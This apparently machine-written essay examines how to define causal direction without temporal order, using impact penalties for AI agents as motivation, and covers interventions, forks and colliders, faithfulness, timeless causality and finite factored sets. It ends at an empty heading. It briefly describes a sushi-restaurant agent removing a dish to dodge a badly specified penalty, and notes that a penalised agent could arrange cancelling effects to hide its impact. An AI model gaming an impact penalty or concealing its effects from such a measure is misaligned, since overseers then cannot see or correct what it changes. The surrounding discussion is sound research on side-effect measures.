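# Defining causal direction without temporal order, for impact measures and side-effect penalties

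## Why an impact penalty needs a direction of causation

An impact penalty reduces an AI agent's reward according to how much the agent has changed its surroundings. It is meant to discourage side effects, which are changes the agent causes that its task did not call for. For example, a robot rewarded only for carrying a box across a room gets its full reward even if it breaks a vase on the way. A designer could add a rule about the vase, but a room holds too many things to list. An impact penalty avoids the need for a list by penalizing change in general.

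Krakovna, Orseau and colleagues (2018), in *Penalizing side effects using stepwise relative reachability*, write the agent's total reward at each step as

r(s, a) − β · d(s_next; s′)

where r is the task reward for taking action a in state s, s_next is the state that follows, and s′ is the baseline, the state with which the designer compares the actual one. The deviation measure d turns the difference between those two states into a number, and β sets how heavily that number weighs. The weight matters because some breakage belongs to the job. An agent can walk round a vase at the cost of a few steps, but it cannot make an omelette without breaking eggs, and a suitable β makes the vase too expensive to break while leaving the eggs affordable.

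An impact penalty depends on what counts as a change by the agent. Krakovna and colleagues simulated a sushi restaurant in which a conveyor belt carries a dish towards a hungry customer while the agent walks to a goal square. If the baseline is the starting state, the penalty counts the dish's disappearance as a deviation when the customer eats it, even though the agent did not cause it. The agent therefore learns to take the dish off the belt before the customer can eat it. Even a penalty on real harm can reduce useful work. *The Helpful Agent Problem* (2026) reports an experiment that penalised language-model agents for granting favours that harmed an absent team. The rate of harm among favours designed as traps fell from 43.9% to 24.1%, but the share of favours granted overall also fell, from 77.5% to 70.5%. This loss is a reason not to penalise changes the agent did not cause.

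The sushi mistake can easily be fixed by comparing the actual world with one in which the agent does nothing. *A Definition of Catastrophic Performance* (2026) describes this baseline as a common choice in the side-effects literature. But "the world in which the agent does nothing" can be read in two ways. We can collect the cases in which the agent does nothing and look at what else is true in them, or we can take a single case, change only the agent's action, and work out what follows. These readings give different results whenever something accompanies the action without resulting from it, and only the second requires a direction of causation.

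### Graphs, equations and interventions

The causal direction between two causally linked variables, X and Y, is whether X causes Y or Y causes X. A causal graph shows this with an arrow from each direct cause to its effect. Unless stated otherwise, the graph has no loops, so following the arrows from a variable never leads back to it. The descendants of X are the variables reachable from X by following arrows forward.

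A structural causal model adds an equation for each variable, giving its value from its direct causes and an outside noise term. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Causal Models* (2018) uses the example of a gas grill, without the noise. Flame equals gas level times igniter, and how well the meat cooks equals flame times whether the meat is on the grill. With the gas at 3, the igniter pressed and the meat on, the flame is 3 and the meat comes out well done. Suppose someone then pours kerosene into the grill and lights it with a match, which fixes the flame at 1. This is an intervention, written do(Flame = 1), which sets a variable from outside so that its usual causes no longer determine its value. To model it, we replace the equation for the flame with "Flame = 1" and leave the other equations alone. The meat now comes out rare, but the gas level stays at 3, because a change by intervention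 spreads only to the variable's descendants, meaning the variables that depend on it directly or indirectly.

That result depends on the rule about which equation to replace, which sets the direction of causation. Algebra alone does not set a direction, because we can rearrange the flame equation to express the gas level in terms of the flame, and the rearranged version is just as true of the undisturbed grill.

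An agent's possible effects are the descendants of its action. *Foundations of a Time-Consistent Counterfactual Actuarial Runtime for Autonomous AI Agents* (2026), a proposal for pricing the risk of what AI agents do, uses almost the same test. Under its definition, an action a has side effects if do(a) and a null action give different probabilities for the next state of some designated outside system, such as a ledger or a database, and the agent cannot freely and instantly undo the change by itself.

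### A robot, a vase and a load

An example is a warehouse where a work order O goes to a robot and, separately, to the crew that loads a conveyor belt. The robot either lifts a vase off the belt (A = 1) or leaves it there to fall off the end and break (A = 0). The crew puts on a heavy load (N = 1) or a light one (N = 0). V is the state of the vase, 1 for intact and 0 for broken, and a camera log L records V. The causal arrows are O → A, O → N, A → V and V → L. So A affects only V and L, not the load N.

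The order O is 1 half the time. When O = 1, the robot lifts the vase with probability 0.9 and the crew loads heavily with probability 0.8. When O = 0, those probabilities are 0.1 and 0.2. For simplicity, we assume that V always equals A and L always equals V.

Suppose someone has records of many shifts and asks how the load differs between shifts with a lift and shifts without. Since both orders are equally common, a lift means that the order was 1 with probability 0.9, and so

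P(N=1 | A=1) = 0.9 × 0.8 + 0.1 × 0.2 = 0.74

P(N=1 | A=0) = 0.1 × 0.8 + 0.9 × 0.2 = 0.26

When an intervention sets the robot's action A, the action is no longer evidence about the order. The order still has even odds, so the load has probability 0.5 × 0.8 + 0.5 × 0.2 = 0.5 whichever value A is given.

| Probability that the variable is 1 | given A=1 | given A=0 | under do(A=1) | under do(A=0) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
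| Order O | 0.9 | 0.1 | 0.5 | 0.5 |
| Load N | 0.74 | 0.26 | 0.5 | 0.5 |
| Vase V | 1 | 0 | 1 | 0 |
| Log L | 1 | 0 | 1 | 0 |

If the penalty adds up the gaps under conditioning, with β = 1, then whenever the robot lifts the vase it is penalized 0.48 for the load and 0.8 for its own instructions. If saving the vase is worth less than the total penalty, the robot lets it break, partly because of a load it never touched. Replacing conditioning with do(A) reduces both of these terms to zero and leaves the terms for the vase and the log unchanged.

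*Low Impact Artificial Intelligences* (Armstrong and Levinstein, 2015) defines an impact penalty using ordinary conditional probability. The agent's utility is u − μR, where u is the task, μ is a weight and R is a penalty on the difference between the world given that the AI comes on and the world given that it does not. Armstrong and Levinstein concede in a footnote that a causal version might be preferable for anyone interested in the AI's consequences, but they set it aside for simplicity. This is fairly harmless in their set-up, where whether the AI comes on depends on a signal through a wire that an unstable gas has a tiny chance of interrupting. If the gas really is random, whether the AI comes on shares no cause with the rest of the world. Conditioning and intervening then agree, much as they do when a coin decides which patients in a trial get the drug. The warehouse robot's action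 depends on a work order instead, so it can share a cause with the rest of the world.

Conditioning on more variables can remove a false penalty, but it can also remove a true one. Among shifts with O = 1, the load is heavy with probability 0.8 whether or not the robot lifts the vase. The order therefore screens off the load from the action: the two are dependent, but become independent once the order is known. Conditioning on the order removes the false penalty for the load. But V also screens off the log from the action, so conditioning on the vase removes the true penalty for the log. Choosing to condition on O and not on V requires already knowing that O is a cause of A and V is an effect.

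Getting an arrow wrong can also make the penalty wrong, and a designer could not detect the mistake from the records. If the arrow between order and action is reversed, the graph becomes A → O → N, as if the robot's lift prompted the order. With suitable equations, this model yields exactly the same frequencies as before, but do(A = 1) now raises the probability of a heavy load to 0.74, and the load becomes an effect of the robot. A designer could test the direction by letting a coin decide A for a month and watching whether the load follows. That would work in a warehouse, though hardly for every variable that a capable agent might affect. The trial also doesn't define causal direction, since, as the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Causation and Manipulability* puts it, an intervention is itself a suitably external *causal* process. The coin has to cause the action and must not share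 a cause with the load.

### The case for letting time decide

The natural answer is that the order came in at 9:00, before the robot moved at 9:01. People often use timing to settle such questions. Kleinberg, in *Time and Causality across the Sciences*, gives the example of heart patients who take up smoking after their diagnosis. Nobody would count the smoking as a cause of the disease. A rule that effects come later than their causes would establish that the robot did not cause the work order, with no need for a trial or a theory.

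The bilking argument, which the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *The Metaphysics of Causation* (2003) traces to Max Black, is meant to show that an effect cannot precede its cause. Suppose that a pattern someone makes on Tuesday caused a clairvoyant's drawing on Monday. Once the drawing existed, anyone could prevent the pattern, and the drawing would then have no cause. Michael Dummett replied that this applies only where people can intervene. A second reply is that in a deterministic world the pattern is already fixed and no one can prevent it, while in an indeterministic world the drawing may have had no cause. The argument therefore does not show that backward causation is impossible, though a designer of warehouse robots may be willing to ignore that possibility.

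Reisach, Weichwald and colleagues (2025) make a more practical argument in *The Case for Time in Causal DAGs* (a DAG, or directed acyclic graph, is a causal graph without loops). They take it as a principle that causes precede effects, and argue that a graph that omits times is ambiguous. For example, in the textbook graph aspirin → headache, the missing arrow from headache to aspirin could mean that the graph only covers taking tablets and later checking for a headache, so the reverse was never in question. It could also mean that headaches do not lead people to take aspirin afterwards, which is false.

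The other half of their argument is about loops. A loop cannot arise if every variable refers to a single moment and causes come first. It can arise once a variable covers several moments, as totals and averages do. Reisach and colleagues therefore separate two reasons why a pair of variables might be free of loops. The first, time-acyclicity, is that the last moment of one variable comes before the first moment of the other. The second, effect-acyclicity, is that no loop exists even though the moments overlap and would allow one. The absence of a loop then has to be argued separately. Their example of a pair that can fail both conditions is sleep and caffeine, since last night's sleep affects this morning's coffee, and over a longer period coffee affects sleep.

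Suppose the warehouse dispatcher reads the camera log before writing the next order. Over a whole shift, the robot's lifts affect the log, the log affects the orders, and the orders affect both the lifts and the loads. Every variable, including the load, is then downstream of the robot's action. Indexing the variables by round shows that the lift in round 1 can affect the load in round 2, through the log and the second order, but not the load in round 1. An impact penalty needs that distinction, which only the time index provides in this case.

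Reisach and colleagues also show that a search using statistics alone can get the direction of causation wrong. In their example, aspirin at time 0 relieves a headache at time 2, and a headache at time 8 keeps the patient off work at time 10, but the researcher records only the average of the two headaches. Aspirin and absence are each statistically dependent on that average but independent of each other. Two separate causes of headache would produce the same pattern, so a standard search algorithm draws an arrow from absence to headache, backwards in time. They advise treating causal order as background knowledge. *seq2cause* (2026), a method for finding causes in sequences of events, also assumes a causal order, which keeps its graph free of loops and allows the graph to be recovered from a single recorded sequence.

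### Where the order of events falls short

Suppose the crew loads the belt at 9:02, a minute after the robot moves. The load comes after the action and statistically depends on it (0.74 against 0.26), so a rule that counts every later, dependent event as an effect penalizes the robot for it. Philosophers call this the problem of joint effects. For example, a fall in air pressure causes a barometer reading to drop and later causes a storm. The drop comes before the storm and is correlated with it, but doesn't cause it.

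*The Metaphysics of Causation* records two replies. One adds a screening-off test, so that a later event counts as an effect only if no common cause accounts for the dependence. The other applies time order only to direct connections, which don't exist between barometer and storm or between lift and load. Both replies give the right answer in the warehouse case if the model includes the work order. If nobody logged the work order, no available test can explain away the dependence between lift and load, and time order wrongly implies that the earlier event caused the later one. Such gaps will be common. *AI Agents Should be Regulated* (2025) makes a related objection to existing impact measures, which is that they require observable states, while advanced agents work in open-ended settings that no one can fully observe. Time order is therefore much better at ruling out effects than at establishing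 them.

The time rule cannot be applied when the data don't record which event came first. A controller that logs to the nearest second may give the lift, the vase's new state and the camera entry the same timestamp. *seq2cause* does not model effects within a single time step, and falls back on the earliest ordering it can observe. Defenders of the time rule reply that causes and effects only appear simultaneous because clocks are coarse, since even an iron ball takes a moment to press down a cushion. That is probably true of the iron ball, but the designer still has only the recorded timestamps to work with.

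Other models don't include time. The grill equations have no dates, and neither do the simultaneous equations for which the economist Herbert Simon devised his "causal ordering". Weinberger (2019) explains that this method still underlies the asymmetry between cause and effect in structural equations. Judea Pearl, whose work made causal graphs popular, warned that relying on time rules out in advance any case in which the temporal order is not well defined. Reisach and colleagues quote this warning and reply that time is real whether or not a model includes it. That seems a fair reply to someone who wants untimed graphs to describe the world, but it is less helpful to someone who has an untimed model and wants to know which way its arrows point.

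One of their own examples also counts against defining causal direction by temporal order alone. Solar flares can cause power outages, but outages never cause flares. An outage today and a flare tomorrow are in the right order for the outage to be the cause, so something other than the order of events rules this out.

A last objection to defining causes as earlier than their effects applies even if causes do always come first. Fernandes, in *The Temporal Asymmetry of Causation*, grants for argument's sake that "earlier" is part of the meaning of "cause", but points out that this leaves open why people use that concept rather than an otherwise identical one without the time requirement. The reason can't be mere convention, because a society can change its conventions, as Sweden did when it switched to driving on the right, but nobody could switch to deciding on Tuesday what to do on Monday.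 Redefining "cause" would not let the robot rewrite the order it received a minute ago, and a definition by time does not explain why the robot can't. That explanation matters to an impact penalty because the penalty is supposed to track what the agent can affect.

Fernandes argues that even if time has a built-in direction that causation follows, that direction would have to show up in physical events for anyone to be sensitive to it, so we would still need to find the asymmetry in those events. Other philosophers, from Kant to Hans Reichenbach, instead define the order of time by the order of causes. This keeps the two aligned, at least locally, but the definition is circular unless causal direction comes from something other than temporal order.

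## Reading direction from patterns of statistical dependence

Reichenbach looked for causal direction in statistics because the laws of motion could not supply it. *As Time Goes By*, an essay on his book *The Direction of Time*, quotes him as saying that the laws of mechanics can establish that event B lies between A and C on a causal line, but not whether the line runs from A to C or from C to A. Causes and effects do differ statistically, in that two effects of one cause usually depend on each other, whereas two causes of one effect usually do not. Philosophers call this the fork asymmetry.

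### Forks and colliders

In a fork, Z causes both X and Y. The two effects are dependent, and Z screens them off from each other:

P(Y | X) > P(Y)

P(Y | X, Z) = P(Y | Z) and P(Y | X, not-Z) = P(Y | not-Z)

The warehouse order, the robot's lift and the crew's load form a fork. Observing a lift raises the probability of a heavy load from 0.5 to 0.74, but makes no difference once we know the order.

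In a collider, X and Y both cause Z, so two arrows meet there. The causes are typically independent, and become dependent once we know the effect:

P(Y | X) = P(Y)

P(Y | X, Z) ≠ P(Y | Z)

To add a collider to the warehouse example, suppose the robot's battery B is charged (B = 1) on half of all shifts, regardless of the order, and that the robot is more likely to lift when the battery is charged.

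| Probability of a lift | Battery charged | Battery low |
|---|---|---|
| Order O = 1 | 1 | 0.8 |
| Order O = 0 | 0.2 | 0 |

The averages for the two orders are still 0.9 and 0.1, so the earlier figures hold. The battery level alone gives no information about the order. Among shifts with a lift, however, O was 1 with probability 1/1.2 = 0.83 if the battery was charged and with probability 1 if it was low, because a robot with a low battery lifts only when O = 1.

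The fork asymmetry also matches temporal order. Papineau (1978), in *Salmon, Statistics, and Backwards Causation*, observed that when holding a third event fixed removes the dependence between two others, the third event comes before both or between them, never after. For example, smokers are more likely to drink, and this remains true both among people who later die of heart failure and among people who don't. If later events caused earlier ones, some of the causal links between earlier events would run through later ones, and holding the later events fixed would remove the dependence. Papineau found no such cases and concluded that later events don't cause earlier ones.

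His definition of a cause doesn't assume that conclusion or mention time. In it, a direct cause belongs to a set of conditions that suffices for the effect and that no rival set "eclipses". A rival eclipses the set if it also suffices, is present whenever the set is, and is sometimes present when the set isn't. A falling barometer doesn't cause rain, because the drop in air pressure is present whenever the barometer falls and also brings rain where there is no barometer.

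But "never after" is too strong. Suppose a printer files a copy of each work order at the end of the shift. If the copies are always right, the copy screens off the lift from the load just as the order does, even though it is made after both. If one copy in a hundred is wrong, some dependence remains. Among shifts whose copy reads 1, the load is heavy in 80% of those with a lift and 75% of those without. The philosopher Frank Arntzenius pointed out more generally that in a deterministic system, every common cause has some later state that occurs if and only if the cause did. Papineau (1993), in *Can We Reduce Causal Direction to Probabilities?*, replied that these later states are scattered collections of microscopic arrangements that no everyday description picks out. That is a fair answer to most of Arntzenius's cases, but it doesn't cover the printer, and computers routinely make perfect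 copies.

### From patterns to arrows

In *A Theory of Inferred Causation*, Pearl (2013) dates the formal treatment of this problem to the mid-1980s, when researchers worked out how graphs relate to statistical dependence. This approach needs more than two variables, because any records of X and Y fit X → Y and Y → X equally well unless we also consider the form of the equations, as some methods in a later section do.

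Kehrenberg (2022) points out in *Statistical Time or Timeless Causality* that three variables allow 25 loop-free graphs. If the only independence in the data is between X and Y, only the collider X → Z ← Y fits. If the only independence is between X and Y given Z, three graphs fit: the fork X ← Z → Y and the two chains X → Z → Y and X ← Z ← Y. More records of the same three variables can't separate these graphs, because they all imply the same independences. *The Metaphysical Structure of Pearl’s Theory of Time* calls such graphs I-equivalent.

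Thomas Verma and Pearl proved in 1990 that two graphs have the same independences exactly when they link the same pairs of variables, ignoring direction, and have the same colliders, counting only colliders whose two causes have no direct link. This result leads to a procedure that first links every pair of variables that remains dependent whatever else is held fixed. Then, wherever X and Y each link to Z but not to each other, it draws both arrows into Z if X and Y can be independent without holding Z fixed. Finally, if one direction for a remaining link would create a new collider or a loop, it chooses the other direction. Pearl's term "statistical time" means any ordering of the variables that agrees with at least one of the simplest graphs that fit the data.

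With only the order, the lift and the load, the procedure draws no arrows. That is why the reversed graph in the earlier example, in which the lift causes the order, matched the records perfectly. With the battery included, the arrows must run O → A ← B, because the battery and the order are independent and both are linked to the lift. This rules out the lift as a cause of the order.

The same reasoning applies to the vase once V and A can differ. So far they have always been equal, and no statistical pattern can order two variables that never differ. Suppose instead that the robot drops one vase in ten. Battery and vase are then dependent, but independent given the lift. If the arrow ran from vase to lift, the lift would be a collider between battery and vase, and the two would be independent. They are dependent, so the arrow runs from lift to vase. Only the direction of the link between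 order and load remains undetermined. This doesn't matter for an impact penalty, because the load is not a descendant of the lift in either case.

The battery also helps identify the causal direction in the case where the time rule failed, when the crew loads the belt after the lift and nobody has logged the work order. The robot lifts on 60% of shifts when the battery is charged and 40% when it is low. If lifting raised the chance of a heavy load from 0.26 to 0.74, that chance would therefore be about 0.55 with a charged battery and 0.45 with a low one. In the records, it is 0.5 for both. So the arrows from the battery and the load both point to the lift, and the load is not an effect of lifting.

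Strictly, a collider only shows that one variable is not an effect of another. *Causal inference and the metaphysics of causation* (Papineau, 2025) gives an example in which anxiety and weight are independent of each other but both correlate with high blood pressure. That pattern suggests that anxiety raises blood pressure. Social class might instead cause both, but the collider still rules out blood pressure as a cause of anxiety. Showing that something is an effect requires further evidence. In the warehouse, holding the lift fixed makes the battery and the vase independent. If a hidden factor caused both the lift and the state of the vase, holding the lift fixed would make the battery and the vase dependent, so the state of the vase is an effect of the lift.

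According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Three Results Concerning Statistical Distinguishability*, if we know the time order of the variables, then under standard assumptions the probabilities determine a single graph. Without the time order, we may need further variables to determine causal direction, as we needed the battery. Papineau cites a theorem that some possible wider set of variables would always settle the direction, but the theorem doesn't guarantee that those variables exist in the world.

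If it does, Papineau shows that causation can be defined briefly: A causes B if and only if A is correlated with B, everything correlated with A is also correlated with B, and something correlated with B is not correlated with A. By this definition, the order counts as a cause of the lift, since the battery is correlated with the lift but not with the order. The lift does not count as a cause of the load, since the battery is correlated with the lift but not with the load. The definition uses neither time nor intervention, though Papineau himself rejects it.

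### Faithfulness

His reason for rejecting it concerns an assumption behind the whole procedure. Spirtes distinguishes two assumptions in *Variable Definition and Causal Inference*. The causal Markov assumption is that, if the model includes all common causes, each variable is independent of its non-effects once we know its immediate causes. The faithfulness assumption is that the data contain no independences beyond those the Markov assumption implies. Inferring "no causal link" from "no dependence", as in the battery argument, relies on faithfulness.

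Faithfulness fails when two causal paths cancel out. In a standard example, birth control pills raise the risk of thrombosis directly but lower it by preventing pregnancies, which also raise the risk. Suppose the risk is 1% for a woman who is neither pregnant nor on the pill, the pill adds 1 point, and pregnancy adds 2. Suppose also that half of the women not on the pill become pregnant and none of the women on it do. The risk is then 2% in both groups. Pills and thrombosis are independent, and each is correlated with pregnancy, so the procedure wrongly identifies pregnancy as a collider, which implies that thrombosis affects whether women become pregnant.

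In an even simpler example from Pearl, a bell rings when two fair coins show the same face. Knowing how one coin landed leaves the chance of the bell at one half, so the bell is independent of each coin taken alone. Any two of the three variables determine the third. The three are therefore statistically interchangeable, and we cannot tell from their frequencies that the bell is the effect.

The usual defence is that exact cancellation would have probability zero if the strengths of the causal links were drawn at random from a continuous range. Papineau accepts this as a working rule for researchers, but warns that near-cancellation is a danger, because in a limited sample a weak dependence looks like none. The defence also depends on nothing adjusting the links, as a thermostat constantly does. On cold days it runs the heating harder, and if it works perfectly, the indoor temperature is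 uncorrelated with the heating that maintains it. An agent penalised for visible dependence between its actions and the world would have a reason to arrange similar cancellations.

### Timeless causality

In 2008 the AI safety writer Eliezer Yudkowsky applied these ideas to a sequence of snapshots, under the name "timeless causality". Each snapshot records two variables, 1 and 2. The values of both in one snapshot generate the next value of variable 1 by a partly random process, and separately generate the next value of variable 2. We have the snapshots laid out in a row but don't know which end came first. Take three neighbours and call them L, M and R, for left, middle and right. Causation runs from left to right if

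P(M2 | M1, L1, L2) = P(M2 | L1, L2)

P(M2 | M1, R1, R2) ≠ P(M2 | R1, R2)

In words, M1 gives no further information about M2 once we know the left-hand values, but it does once we know only the right-hand values. If instead the equality holds on the right and the inequality on the left, causation runs from right to left.

In Yudkowsky's illustration, two siblings, Alpha and Betty, may throw rocks at a window when their parents are away. Suppose each then throws independently with probability 0.5, and any throw breaks the window. If we know that the parents are away, learning whether Alpha threw a rock doesn't change the probability that Betty did. This is the screening-off pattern of a fork. The broken window is a collider, so the siblings' choices become dependent if we know only that it broke. The probability that Betty threw a rock is then 2/3, and learning that Alpha didn't raises that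 probability to 1.

Kehrenberg writes the test as a pair of equations with independent noise and says that the data will always reveal the direction. Usually they do. Take

G_t = 0.5 G_{t−1} + noise

H_t = 0.5 G_{t−1} + 0.5 H_{t−1} + noise

where the two noise terms are independent, normally distributed and of equal variance. After the system has settled into a steady pattern, G and H are independent given the snapshot before them and have a correlation of about −0.08 given the snapshot after. The direction is there, though it would take something like a thousand snapshots to see it. But if each variable is half its own previous value plus a quarter of the other's, again with equal noise, the correlation is zero on both sides. The settled sequence has the same statistics forwards and backwards, and the test gives no answer.

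A reader of Yudkowsky's essay offered a case in which the test gives the wrong answer. On Monday someone spends the money in two bank accounts, L1 and L2, on the largest two windows of equal mass that it will buy, with masses M1 and M2. On Tuesday vandals break both, leaving a mass R1 of glass inside the house and R2 outside. Suppose the accounts hold £300 in total and glass costs either £5 or £10 a kilogram. Given only the balances, M2 could be 30 or 15 kilograms, and M1 settles which, so M1 adds information about M2 beyond L1 and L2. But M2 can be calculated from the broken glass alone, as (R1 + R2)/2, so M1 adds nothing once R1 and R2 are known, and the test wrongly identifies the broken glass as the cause of the purchase.

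Another reader called this cheating because M1 always equals M2. The first reader asked whether it would still be cheating if one window had twice the mass of the other. It would, because either mass would still determine the other exactly. The test assumes that the process generates the two values separately, but the buyer chose them together.

The example's second fault is that it omits the price of glass, which affects both masses and so belongs with the left-hand values. Once we include it, the money and the price determine M2, and M1 adds nothing. The test then finds equality on both sides and gives no answer instead of a wrong one. A little independent variation restores the right answer. If each window leaves the factory a few grams too heavy or too light, one window's error doesn't help predict the other's, given the money and the price. But given 30 kilograms of broken glass, a first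 window of 15.01 kilograms means that the second weighed 14.99. So for the test to work, the record must include every common cause, and each variable must have its own source of randomness. Yudkowsky acknowledged the need for randomness, noting that the test wouldn't work if each state had exactly one possible successor and one possible predecessor.

### Papineau against Price

Statistical patterns could be evidence of causal direction, or they could be what it consists of. In 1993 Papineau defended the view that causal direction consists of these patterns. He assumed that causally linked variables are correlated, that unlinked ones are independent, and that common causes and intermediate causes screen off the correlations they produce. He argued that causal direction is just the one way of drawing arrows between variables that satisfies all three assumptions.

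The philosopher Huw Price objected that causation can have a direction where the fork asymmetry is absent, as in a world in thermodynamic equilibrium or a purely microscopic system. Papineau answered that we can imagine causal direction in such cases, but that it couldn't exist there. He compared this to temperature, which we can imagine without the motion of molecules even though it is nothing more than that motion.

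The symmetric version of the G and H equations makes Price's objection more concrete. The settled data have no direction, yet anyone who gave H a random kick would see only the later values change. Papineau could reply that the kick is a further variable, correlated with what follows and independent of what went before, so the wider set of data does have a direction. That seems right, but the kick comes from an agent, and Price held that agents project causal direction onto the world from their own standpoint.

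Papineau wanted to explain what agents can do in terms of statistics, rather than the reverse. Raising the probability of an outcome can't explain causal direction alone, because if high air pressure makes a high barometer reading more likely, a high reading also makes high pressure more likely. He therefore appealed to robustness. The link from pressure to reading holds however the pressure arose, while the link from reading to pressure depends on how the reading arose. If high pressure normally accompanies 90% of high readings but occurs half the time overall, it will accompany only half of the high readings that someone produces by turning the dial at random.

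Nancy Cartwright pointed out that this kind of argument shows only that the backward link changes when someone intervenes, not that it disappears. One of Papineau's replies was that a link whose strength varies with circumstances is no use for making decisions, and so could be called non-causal. By that standard, a drug that works better in younger patients would not count as a cause of their recovery, though it surely is one.

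By 2025 Papineau had abandoned the view that causal direction consists of correlations. In 1993 he had argued that cancellation could mislead us about a few variables but never about every larger set containing them. He now holds that cancelling paths are possible, though unlikely, so causal structure must be more than the correlations it usually produces. His new account relies on the independence of the noise terms in a system of equations, which a later section discusses. The new view seems better, because in the pill example the drug causes clots whether or not the totals balance, and an impact penalty should count them.

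### The choice of variables

Even where statistical time exists, its agreement with physical time needs an explanation. Pearl (2000) restates his "temporal bias conjecture" that in most natural phenomena, physical time agrees with at least one statistical time. His student Alex Balke tried to test it on economic time series, but the results were inconclusive because he lacked adequate data. Pearl still believed the conjecture, though he suggested in *Causality* that the agreement may come from the variables people choose and not from the physical world.

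The one-way version of the G and H equations shows how this could happen. Suppose we stop recording H and record K = H + 0.1G instead. This loses no information, because we can compute H from G and K. But K now contains a tenth of G's noise, so G and K are correlated (by about 0.1) given the snapshot before. Given the snapshot after, the added tenth of G exactly offsets the negative correlation between G and H, so G and K are independent. The same process, recorded in different variables, therefore passes Yudkowsky's test in the opposite direction. Pearl describes the general method of choosing coordinates that make the noise uncorrelated in reverse.

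Pearl and Verma speculated that people prefer variables whose statistical time runs forwards because predicting the future helped their ancestors survive more than explaining the past did. If so, creatures with other needs might describe the same events using variables whose arrows point the other way. The essay *why do minimal bayes nets often correspond to causal models* raises the related question of why the simplest graph that fits a set of independences should have anything to do with the effects of interventions.

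The algebra doesn't favour treating G and H as the real variables and K as an artificial mixture, because H is equally a mixture of G and K, namely K − 0.1G. Interventions alone don't settle the question either. Spirtes notes that whether an action counts as setting one variable alone depends on which other variables are in the model. For example, setting G changes K if H is held fixed, but changes H if K is held fixed. This ambiguity could also affect an impact score, and it partly motivates finite factored sets, which start from the ways a set of possibilities can factor instead of from a given list of variables.

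## Reading direction from the way possibilities factor

Pearl's procedure starts from variables already chosen. In *Temporal Inference with Finite Factored Sets*, Scott Garrabrant (2021) argues that this choice determines much of what is usually credited to the statistics. For example, a doctor who misidentifies a symptom may then reason from the wrong variables.

Running the procedure on every variable we can define on the same data would not solve the problem, because many of those variables are functions of one another. In *Factored space models*, Garrabrant, Wache and colleagues (2024) give the example of a list of numbers, their average and a noisy reading of the average. Once we know either the list or the average, the other gives no further information about the reading. No causal graph can represent both independences and still link the reading to the list and the average.

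Garrabrant's alternative, finite factored sets, starts with a set of possibilities and treats every variable on it equally.

### Factors and histories

A partition puts each possibility in exactly one group, so it works like a question. With the four possibilities 0, 1, 2 and 3, "small or large?" separates {0, 1} from {2, 3}, and "even or odd?" separates {0, 2} from {1, 3}. Every variable is a partition in this sense, because it groups the possibilities by its value.

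A factorization is a set of questions, each with at least two answers, such that every combination of answers picks out exactly one possibility. For the numbers 0 to 3, "small or large?" and "even or odd?" form a factorization. For instance, only 3 is both large and odd. Adding "inner or outer?", which separates {1, 2} from {0, 3}, would break the factorization, because no number is small, even and inner. But this question could replace either of the others, which makes three factorizations with two questions each. The single question "which number is it?" is a fourth. Eight possibilities have 1,681 factorizations, and twelve have 13,638,241.

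The questions in a factorization are called its factors. In an interview with Filan (2021), *Finite Factored Sets with Scott Garrabrant*, Garrabrant described them as independent sources of randomness. If X partly determines Y, X and Y can't both be factors. Instead, one factor might determine X and another might supply the extra randomness in Y, much like the noise terms of a structural causal model.

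The history of a variable is the smallest set of factors that determines its value. Two variables are orthogonal if their histories share no factors. X is before Y if Y's history contains all of X's history, and strictly before Y if Y's history also contains at least one other factor.

*Finite Factored Sets*, a talk published by Garrabrant's employer, the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, illustrates these definitions with the Game of Life, a grid of cells that live or die at each step depending on their own state and their neighbours' states. The factors are the starting states of the cells. A cell's state after one step depends on nine starting cells, and its state after two steps depends on 25, including those nine, so the earlier state is strictly before the later one. Cells far enough apart are orthogonal. The ordering depends only on what we would need to know to work out each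 state, not on a clock.

Garrabrant also proves that X is before Y exactly when every variable orthogonal to Y is orthogonal to X. This is close to the definition of causation that Papineau stated and rejected, but it uses shared factors instead of correlation. His objection doesn't apply here because cancelling paths don't remove a factor from a history, so in the thrombosis example, taking the pill still comes before the clot.

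Histories can change when we learn something. Suppose we toss two coins and learn only that they match. Each coin's result now determines the other's, so the history of each, given the match, includes both coins. In general, the history of X given some fact is the smallest set of factors that meets two conditions. The set must determine X among the possibilities that fit the fact, and the fact must not tie any factor in the set to a factor outside it. X and Y are orthogonal given Z if, for every value of Z, their histories given that value don't overlap.

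Garrabrant's main theorem is that X and Y are orthogonal given Z if and only if they are independent given Z under every assignment of probabilities that keeps the factors independent of one another. The bell that rings when two fair coins match is independent of each coin but not orthogonal to either, because the independence relies on the coins being fair. If one coin lands heads 51% of the time, the bell depends on the other coin.

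### Direction from two bits

Suppose many trials each produce two bits, with these frequencies:

| First bit, second bit | Frequency | Do the bits differ? |
|---|---|---|
| 0, 0 | 1% | No |
| 0, 1 | 9% | Yes |
| 1, 0 | 81% | Yes |
| 1, 1 | 9% | No |

The bits are dependent, since the second is 0 in 10% of the trials where the first is 0 and in 90% of those where it is 1. As with any two variables, a causal graph over the bits alone does not determine the causal direction between them.

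Garrabrant's approach also includes a variable for whether the bits differ. They differ in 90% of trials whatever the first bit is, so this variable is independent of the first bit. It depends on the second bit, since the bits differ in 99% of trials when the second bit is 0 and in 50% when it is 1.

If the independence reflects orthogonality, the first bit must be strictly before the second. H1 and H2 are the histories of the two bits, and HD is the history of whether they differ.

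1. We can work out the first bit from the second bit and whether they differ. Every factor in H1 is therefore in H2 or HD.
2. H1 and HD have no factor in common, so all of H1 is in H2. The first bit is before the second.
3. We can also work out whether the bits differ from the two bits themselves, so every factor in HD is in H1 or H2. Since none is in H1, all of HD is in H2.
4. HD is not empty, because the bits sometimes differ and sometimes don't. H2 therefore contains at least one factor that H1 lacks, and the first bit is strictly before the second.

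This proof covers every factored set that fits these facts, including those with hidden factors. In a longer example with a third bit, Garrabrant uses conditional orthogonality to order all three.

We would see the frequencies above if something flipped the first bit 90% of the time to produce the second. Pearl's procedure would find the same direction if someone supplied the flip as a third variable, because the second bit would then be a collider. Garrabrant's method has the advantage of finding the direction without being given the flip.

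The method can also favour some concepts over others. Suppose a symbol is 0 or 1 and, independently, blue or green. Following the philosopher Nelson Goodman, we could call it "grue" if it is a green 0 or a blue 1. The algebra is symmetrical, since we can define colour from number and grueness just as easily as grueness from number and colour. But number is independent of colour, while it depends on grueness unless the probabilities are even, so colour comes before grueness.

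### Histories on the conveyor belt

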